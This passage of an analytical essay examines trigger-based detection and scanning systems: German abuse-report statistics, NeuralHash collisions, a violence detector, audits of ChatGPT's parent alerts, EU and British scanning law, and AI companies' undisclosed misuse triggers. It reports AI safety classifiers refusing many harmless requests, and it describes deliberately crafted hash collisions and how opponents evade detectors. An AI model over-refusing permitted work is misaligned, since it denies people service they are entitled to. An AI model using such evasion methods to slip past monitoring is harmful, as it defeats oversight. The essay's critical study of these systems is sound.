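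In 2024 Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from the US clearing house and considered 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law, according to an official summary, BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The German parliament's paper, Bundestag (2025), gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, about half of that year's total. heise's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the BKA as saying that the 2024 reports led it to pass cases to state authorities about 16,000 times.

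This 48% is not a fair measure of the detectors' error rate, because a picture can break American law or a company's rules without being a crime in Germany. Several reports may also concern one suspect, which would reduce the number of referrals. The reason makes little difference to an innocent sender, because the police have received the report either way.

The German figures also do not separate message scanning from other sources of reports. Across the EU, only 36% of the clearing house's 2024 reports came from chat, messaging or email services. Most governments did not tell the Commission how many reports were fit to investigate, and the Commission could not link convictions to reports.

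### Unrelated pictures with the same hash

Apple's test on 100 million harmless photos measured accidental matches. In August 2021, within two weeks of Apple's announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and published it. Others soon made pairs of unrelated pictures with identical hashes, including a photo of a dog and a grey pattern. A search of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos used by AI researchers, also found two pairs of different photos that matched by chance.

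Two accidental matches among roughly a trillion possible pairs is a low rate, and gives no reason to doubt Apple's estimate of accidental errors. The deliberate collisions were more troubling, because an attacker can make as many as they like, and Apple had assumed in its threshold calculation that false matches were independent accidents. Apple replied that the published version was not the final one and pointed to its second hash, which it kept secret. Apple never launched the system, so nobody tested that check or the human reviewers in use.

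### A violence detector on unfamiliar footage

Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues describe cameras that record a clip only when software detects violence (*Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, June 2026). The detector is fallible, but the system strictly controls the release of clips. It encrypts each clip at once and uses threshold secret sharing to split the key among a group of people. By default, more than half of them must approve before anyone can watch the clip, so a group of nine would need five votes.

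They tested three versions of the detector on 6,105 clips from three public collections, one of street-camera footage and two of more varied scenes. The best version, after learning from all three collections, classified 93.5% of 918 new clips correctly. But the score ranged from 99.4% on one collection to 82.8% on another, and it fell much further when the detector met a collection it had not learned from:

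| Collections used for training | Accuracy on new clips from the same collections | Accuracy on a collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| One | 78.5–99.4% | 58.3–72.0% |
| Two | 88.8–98.2% | 66.7–79.3% |
| All three | 92.2–93.5% | Not tested |

The worst results were not much better than guessing, which gets half the answers right when violent and harmless clips are equally common. A city that installed the detector on its own cameras could expect results like those in the right-hand column until it had collected and labelled local footage.

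Real cameras also record far less violence than these collections contain. The study doesn't report false alarms separately, but if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless clips, a camera that produced 10,000 harmless clips a day would store about 500 of them.

Coşkun and colleagues argue that encryption limits the harm, because a false alarm creates a locked file that nobody has watched. That is an advantage over sending the clip straight to a guard. But the group has to vote before seeing the clip, so it can't tell a false alarm from an assault. If members approve every request, they expose everyone the detector flags by mistake, and if they usually refuse, they leave assaults uninvestigated. They could wait for a victim or witness to come forward, and the detector would then serve mainly to preserve evidence. The number of assaults it missed would matter more in that case, because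 the system keeps no footage of them.

### Dangerous requests to AI models

AI companies publish less about how often their alarms are right. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that an improved set of classifiers, which block dangerous requests, refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If one request in a million were dangerous, the classifiers would refuse about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one they received. But a refusal exposes nobody's data, and a company may set a stricter standard for alerts.

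None of the 62 vendor transcripts that Anthropic's AI model flagged showed worrying misuse. Even a nearly perfect detector would have produced only false alarms if none of the vendors' staff had misused the models.

Even counting correct alerts is difficult with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, because the company learns whether an alert was right only if the customer investigates and reports back.

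### Alerts that did not reach parents

ChatGPT has a trigger-based alert system for parents. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive a warning about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents cannot read the chats. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send each warning, so teenagers have more privacy from their parents than from OpenAI. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that the company has said it would rather send a false alarm than stay silent.

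Two groups tested the alerts in autumn 2026 using fictional teenage users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, describes an experiment with more than a dozen new free accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers played four characters, aged 13 to 17, who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

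The institute also ran longer tests on two other accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for crisis help:

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that called for crisis help | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens | 990 | 541 | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

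Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) took its headline from the second row. Two out of 450 is a poor measure of missed alarms, because many of the prompts needed no alert and a parent doesn't need 251 warnings about one child. A better measure is whether each parent got an alert in time. Both long-running accounts produced alerts, though late in one case, and none of the new accounts did.

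The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a teenager's statements are. OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, a requirement it added to its help page only afterwards. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer, and the institute stood by its interpretation. Another possible explanation is that the new accounts were free, while those that produced alerts were apparently paid.

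The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, ran a separate test from 13 to 16 October. According to Brinsa, it used four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent at least a day beforehand. Researchers asked each account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for each question. They pressed further when the first answer was safe.

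The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later received another. The American and Canadian parents received no warnings in at least five days. None of the four was warned about eating disorders. The group's summary, in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), describes alerts as failing "in almost all cases", although two of the four parents received at least one. The 41% in the headline refers to harmful answers, not missed alerts. OpenAI questioned the method and said it was reviewing the findings.

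The quick alerts in Britain and Ireland suggest that the system doesn't always need weeks of history, but the lack of alerts in North America shows that being linked for a day is not always enough. With so few accounts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software missed those conversations or a reviewer decided not to send a warning. Both tests show that a parent cannot safely take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

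Neither group measured false alarms. OpenAI could miss fewer crises by alerting parents more readily, but it would also wrongly tell more parents that their child might be suicidal. Even a correct alert could endanger some children, such as the institute's character with an abusive father.

### Testing a detector without reading everyone's data

Reviewers can count false alarms by checking the flagged items, but to count misses they would have to search the unflagged data, which the system is designed to prevent. Even if they were allowed to sample that data at random, it would hardly help. In the example of one plotter per million people, a detector that catches 99% of plotters misses one per 100 million people. Researchers who read the data of a million unflagged people would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

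Auditors can avoid this by planting their own cases, as both groups did with ChatGPT. Because they wrote the messages, they know the right answers and can measure misses without reading anyone else's data. This works even if the system releases only a label. If a detector catches all 300 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. Auditors can also plant harmless cases to measure false alarms.

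Planted cases are hard to make realistic. A new account has no history, and an auditor may not anticipate what a real offender would do. A company that recognises the test accounts can treat them differently, so the tests should be unannounced and come from ordinary-looking accounts. Planting some material, such as real abuse images, is unlawful without special permission, and other planted cases could lead the police to visit the auditor.

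Volunteers could let auditors compare their private data with the detector's decisions. If the detector flagged ten of 10,000 innocent volunteers, its actual false-alarm rate would probably lie between 0.05% and 0.18%, which is precise enough for many decisions. But volunteers may differ from everyone else, and people with confidential work would tend to refuse. Plotters would certainly refuse, so auditors could use this method to measure false alarms but would learn almost nothing about plots the detector misses.

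Appeals uncover errors that reviewers missed, and the person appealing can choose what to reveal. Meta restored about 1,800 of the 76,900 items that European users appealed in 2024, while Google reinstated 19 of 216 accounts. The Commission drew no conclusion from such differences because the companies did not explain their decisions. Some innocent people will not appeal because they are embarrassed or have confidential material to protect, and guilty people may appeal in the hope of a mistake. Suspects in secret investigations cannot appeal because nobody has told them about the alert, and people the detector failed to flag have nothing to appeal.

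Police could also take crimes they discover in other ways and check whether the detector had flagged the offender beforehand. This would estimate how often the detector misses real cases, without exposing innocent people. But the system would have to keep a record of its decisions, and offenders caught by other means may be less careful than those who are never caught.

### People who try to avoid detection

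These tests measure performance only on the kinds of people and cases they include, and people who expect monitoring behave differently. Abelson and colleagues write that knowledgeable opponents can evade both perceptual hashes and machine-learning detectors. Many people can also avoid a detector by choosing a service that doesn't scan. In 2024 the clearing house received 344,000 reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services, down from about 832,000 in 2023. It attributes part of a similar worldwide fall to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

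For many crimes, catching only careless offenders can still be worthwhile, as Levy and Robinson argue about abuse images. Evasion weakens the argument from catastrophic risk much more, because a single missed person might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so Bostrom's case depends on near-perfect reliability.

Bostrom estimates that the danger is proportional to the logarithm of the number of willing attackers. A detector that stopped 99% of 8,000 attackers would leave 80, reducing the logarithm from 3.9 to 1.9 and roughly halving the risk. If half of the 8,000 knew how to avoid it, the risk would fall by only about 8%. In either case, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would expose eight million innocent people. A more sensitive detector would catch more of the careless plotters and expose many more innocent people, but it might do little about the plotters who had learned to avoid it.

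The case for this monitoring is stronger where an attacker cannot simply go elsewhere. People discussing a pathogen can change messaging apps, but building one may require DNA from a limited number of suppliers. The base rate of attackers is probably also higher among people who order sequences from dangerous viruses, because few people ever do, so checking those orders would expose fewer innocent people for each attacker caught.

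## Who sets the trigger and whether it can be kept from widening

The people whose data the detector reads have rarely all agreed to the trigger, though supporters of these systems usually call it "agreed". A business agrees by signing a contract, a user by accepting terms of service, and a public through its legislature. Each kind of agreement justifies different things and leaves some people out.

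### Who has agreed

Suppose a law firm buys an AI service that checks prompts for signs of a planned cyberattack. The firm's lawyers can read the contract, bargain over it and choose another supplier when it ends. Their agreement justifies a good deal of monitoring of the firm's own work, but it is a much weaker justification for reading the papers of its clients, who may not know the detector exists.

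The terms may change even after a contract is signed. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule made an exception to zero-retention contracts that some customers already had. Those customers could keep their old terms only by not using the new models. That choice is tolerable while rival companies offer different terms, but poor if they all adopt the same rule.

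Ordinary users have less bargaining power. According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), American technology companies usually seek users' consent through privacy policies, and people often question whether this is legally sufficient. Users cannot negotiate these policies or accept them on behalf of the people they talk to. Clicking "accept" plausibly justifies a check that most users expect and benefit from, such as a virus filter, but it is weak support for comparing their photos with a secret list and reporting matches to the police. Users who object can leave the service, but this is practical only if their friends move too.

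A legislature can bind people who would never consent, which any system meant to catch offenders must do. In return, people should be able to read the rule, challenge it in court and vote out the politicians who passed it. Those who object usually have no right to withdraw. Some of the people monitored cannot vote, such as children, and foreigners who write to someone in the country.

European law permits "voluntary" scanning of messages, a term that can mislead because the company makes the choice, not the user. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German bar association, argues that scanning everybody without suspicion does not become compatible with the rule of law just because providers choose to do it (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Because companies can choose, users can at least look for a service that has decided not to scan.

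### Apple's promise to refuse

When Apple announced in August 2021 that it planned to check photos, critics immediately asked what it would do if a government told it to add other pictures to the list. Apple replied in a published FAQ that it would refuse any such demand, and that it had refused government demands to weaken its users' privacy before.

On 3 September Apple postponed the plan, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. In December 2022 it told the magazine Wired that it had dropped it. Apple said children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data", and that it would put more effort into a feature that warns children about nude pictures. The same day, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for photos in its online storage.

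Apple gave fuller reasons in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also wrote that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of other encrypted services, an objection Apple had answered with a promise in 2021.

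The letter is good evidence of what a well-informed company came to believe, but the system never ran, so the letter is not good evidence that the trigger would have been widened. Apple may also have had its reputation in mind. A later dispute shows more clearly how far a promise to refuse protects users. In February 2025, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered access to encrypted cloud data, Apple stopped offering the new encryption to users in Britain. Apple did not build the access, but its British customers lost the protection anyway. A company that refuses a lawful order may have to withdraw the product, and Apple would find it much harder to withdraw the iPhone than an optional setting.

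### Earlier filters and their later uses

Other filters have run long enough to provide direct evidence of whether triggers widen. In 2004 the British internet company BT introduced Cleanfeed, which blocked web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child abuse material. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge ordered BT to do so with Cleanfeed. The studios' case was stronger because BT already had the technology and could extend it cheaply.

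Companies themselves have also widened the use of hash lists. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. They modelled it on the method they already used for child abuse images but kept it as a separate list.

Both changes happened in public and for reasons that many people would accept. They support the claim that a working filter attracts new uses, but they are weaker evidence that a government will secretly add political pictures. No such addition to a major child abuse list has come to light in more than a decade of scanning. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders cannot read the lists and might have missed one.

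### The European proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law to make online services detect and report child abuse images and grooming. The authorities could have ordered a service to scan even end-to-end encrypted messages, which would have required client-side scanning, as explained by Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both rejected that part, but they replaced it with very different plans:

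| Text | Whose messages companies could scan | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, May 2022 | Everyone's, on a service that received an order | Included |
| Parliament's position, November 2023 | Specific users', after a court order | Excluded |
| Council's position, November 2025 | Everyone's, if the company chose to | No duty to scan |
| Temporary rules, July 2026 | Everyone's, if the company chooses to | Excluded |

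Parliament's version is compulsory but targeted, while the Council's is optional but can cover everyone. *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* (Paulic, 2025) reports that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, told members of Parliament he was disappointed by the Council's text and preferred Parliament's.

In December 2020, the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications began to cover messaging services, which left companies without a legal basis for the scanning they were already doing. The EU permitted the scanning under a temporary exception from August 2021, which it extended once, until 3 April 2026. When the Commission asked for two more years, Parliament voted by 458 to 103 for a version with changes (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). The Council of the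 EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026) describes these changes as significant limits on the exception's scope. Parliament and the Council could not agree, Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March, and the exception lapsed. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*, 2026).

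In July the Council sent a new version back to Parliament for a second reading, where a different voting rule applies. The Council's text stands unless more than half of all members, including absent ones, vote to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the rules, 276 voted to keep them and 17 abstained. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes these figures from Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the law. Rejection needed 361 votes, so the rules survived. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary also fell short of 361, with 322 votes for and 255 against.

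Parliament did vote to exclude encrypted messages. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) does not apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Without the words "will be", a company might have claimed permission to scan a message on the phone just before encrypting it.

The procedure was lawful, and elected governments supported the result. But in the European Parliament, the only directly elected EU institution, more members voted against the rules than for them. The claim that the European public agreed to this trigger therefore depends mainly on the governments' support.

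Negotiators had not settled the permanent law by early December 2026. At least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). A year earlier, in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2025), Italy had asked for scanning to be limited to known material, or at most to new material that investigators had found by traditional means. Parliament wanted searches limited to known images and specific users, with a judge's approval.

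Encrypted messages were also less protected than press reports of their exclusion suggested. The Council's June note places encrypted communications within the scope of the permanent law, but says that it creates no obligation to decrypt them. Under that law, a company with no obligation to scan could still choose client-side scanning, which the temporary rules do not permit. Reuter reports a warning from the German bar association that Ireland, then chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thought this could allow client-side scanning.

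Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against the plans. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF warned children's safety was at risk unless the two sides agreed "without delay".

The European trigger has narrowed in one respect since 2022 and may widen in others. The plan to make companies scan everyone's encrypted messages is gone, and opponents of scanning deserve much of the credit. But a temporary exception that legislators introduced in 2021 may become permanent. A compromise the Council's chair proposed this spring would extend voluntary scanning to hosting services, which store users' files. Negotiators have also provisionally agreed that the law should cover written instructions on how to find, groom and abuse children.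 Few people would defend such manuals, but including them shows that a trigger can widen openly, with good reasons for each addition.

### Britain's unused power

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows compulsory scanning. Section 121 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse content in public posts or private messages. Ofcom can order a similar search for terrorist content, but only in public posts. The act does not exempt encrypted services.

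Before issuing an order, Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet accuracy standards approved by a minister. Shortly before the bill passed, the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where scanning was technically feasible. This statement did not change the text of the law, though Signal and WhatsApp had threatened to leave the country and some of their supporters treated it as a retreat.

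Ofcom has apparently accredited no technology yet, and three years without an order are evidence of caution. But the next government may be less cautious, and it could begin scanning private messages for child abuse without a new act of Parliament, though it would need one to search them for terrorist content.

### What the safeguards can prove

Certification by several independent bodies in different countries protects a list against one corrupt supplier. The permanent European law would instead have a single EU Centre supply the databases that companies use for detection. Under the provisional agreement, Parliament could appoint an independent expert to the centre's management board, but the expert would have no vote.

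Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer's 2023 paper describes a stronger safeguard, a proof that a particular lawful picture is not on a secret list. Such a proof could work with Apple's table. In the earlier example, the secret multiplier was 5, so the table stored a listed picture with the value 7 as 35. Suppose a protest group asks about its leaflet, which has the value 8. The company publishes 40 and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it multiplied 8 by the same secret it used for the table. Anyone can then check that 40 is not in any of the cells where the leaflet would have to be, without learning the secret or which pictures are on the list.

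A group that fears a search for its leaflet would value proof that the leaflet's hash is not on the list. But the proof covers only one hash in one version of the list, so the group would have to ask again after every update, and also ask about altered copies, which might have different hashes. Nobody could check every lawful picture, so people have to guess which ones a government might add. The company also has to stop offenders from using these requests to test real abuse images, so somebody has to decide which requests it must answer.

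A public log can show when the list changed. Each entry would contain a hash of the new list and a hash of the previous entry, so the company could not secretly change earlier entries. If the log also stated the number of pictures added, people could ask why a list that usually grew by a thousand a week had grown by 40,000 just before an election. The count would do little to reveal a small addition, though, and a government looking for a single leaflet might need to add only one picture.

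Scheffler and colleagues' protocol instead reveals mistakes after they happen, by eventually notifying people about false matches. These notices would let victims complain and help outsiders count errors. The EU's temporary rules require less notice. Companies must tell all users that they scan, but they have to explain how to seek redress only to people whose content they remove, whose account they block or whose service they suspend. A company could mistakenly report someone to the police, leave their account open and never have to tell them. For the permanent law, negotiators have provisionally agreed that users should not learn about a report for six months. A delay is reasonable when the suspicion is right, because a notice could lead an offender to destroy evidence, but it also makes innocent people wait to correct the error.

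Expiry dates force legislators to decide again, which can matter, though they do not prove anything about the list. In the case of the European exception, Parliament used the lapse of the old rules to get encrypted messages excluded. The effect was limited, since the scanning was lawful again within four months. The Commission must report on whether the temporary rules are proportionate, and has 18 months from their entry into force to do so. The report is due early in 2028, shortly before the rules expire on 3 April, so legislators will have little time to use its findings.

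### When the legislature changes the trigger

Even if all these safeguards work, a parliament could still add protest leaflets to the list. The certifying bodies would approve the new entries because the law required them to, and the log would record the change correctly. The company could no longer prove that a leaflet was absent from the list. Certifiers in other countries might refuse to sign, but the parliament could then ban phones that required their signatures.

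Engineers cannot solve this by making the trigger impossible to change, because the system could then never respond to new crimes and its designers would have more power than an elected parliament. A constitution can restrain the parliament instead. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the European Parliament, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The preamble to the temporary rules says that measures which "permanently involve a general and indiscriminate monitoring" of everyone's communications interfere with the right to confidentiality. The rules are therefore justified partly by being temporary, and a permanent version would lack that justification.

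The safeguards are still worth having, because they can force a government that wants a wider search to ask for it in public. This gives opponents, courts and companies a chance to resist, as they did in Europe. The safeguards give much less protection where courts obey the government and critics go to prison.

### What AI companies count as a trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than a legislature, wrote the triggers they use for business customers. Both have published broad categories. Anthropic's include attempts to develop cyber weapons, and OpenAI's include "severe risk activity". A bank's security team, which tests its employer's defences by attacking them, needs to know which activities would set off a trigger.

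Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its exact criteria by August. That month, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected that businesses could not tell when Anthropic might change its definition of unsafe behaviour. Shiina and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's September white paper, report that its signals are predefined, but a company can define a signal in advance without making it public.

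The risk of evasion is a fair reason to keep some details secret, but the companies can still publish the definition of each category, examples of what does and doesn't fall within it, the number of alerts and the date of every change. Independent auditors could examine the rest. Without some of this, a customer who signs the contract is letting the company decide what the trigger is, rather than agreeing to a specific one.

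### The comparison with bank reporting

De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a legislature could require AI companies to monitor for catastrophic misuse without giving up privacy. One weakness of private monitoring, he says, is that a customer banned for trying to design a virus can move to another company that knows nothing about the attempt. American companies may disclose an emergency to the authorities but have no clear duty to do so.

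One model is the American law on child abuse images, which requires companies to report any they find but not to search for them. Courts have upheld the law partly because it lets companies decide whether to search. However, De Mello Barreto points out that a company can avoid the duty to report by not searching.

His other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). In de Mello Barreto's account, it mattered that the act gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process, covered specific kinds of transaction, and had a clear connection to law enforcement. An AI law could similarly require monitoring for a few dangerous patterns, and legal process before the government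 saw anything else.

De Mello Barreto recognises that conversations with an AI system can be much more intimate than bank records. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to records of where a phone had been, even though a telephone company held them. The court considered how revealing the records were, how much they covered and whether people could avoid creating them. De Mello Barreto thinks all three factors raise concerns about AI monitoring, though the last is the weakest for now because people choose to type their questions. He therefore suggests stronger safeguards than banks have. Software would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk. Companies would delete data after a set time unless a warrant preserved it, and police could not use the data to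 pursue other crimes. An independent board would watch for any widening of the trigger, and users could sue over improper access.

These proposals would fit a trigger-based system well, and a statute would give the public more say than a company's private criteria do. But the history of the banking law suggests that a statute may not keep the trigger from widening. In the early 1970s the Treasury made banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Fifty years later the threshold was the same but prices had risen about sevenfold, so it covered far more ordinary transactions. In the 1990s Congress and the Treasury added a general duty to report suspicious activity, and after September 11 they extended it to more kinds of business. Two of the justices who upheld the original act had warned that a significant extension of its reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

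Deciding whether a conversation is a step towards a biological weapon takes judgement, unlike checking whether a cash deposit exceeds $10,000. It is more like deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, which American law forbids banks to tell customers about. An AI law copied closely from the banking rules would therefore undermine de Mello Barreto's safeguard, because users cannot sue over a report they never hear about.
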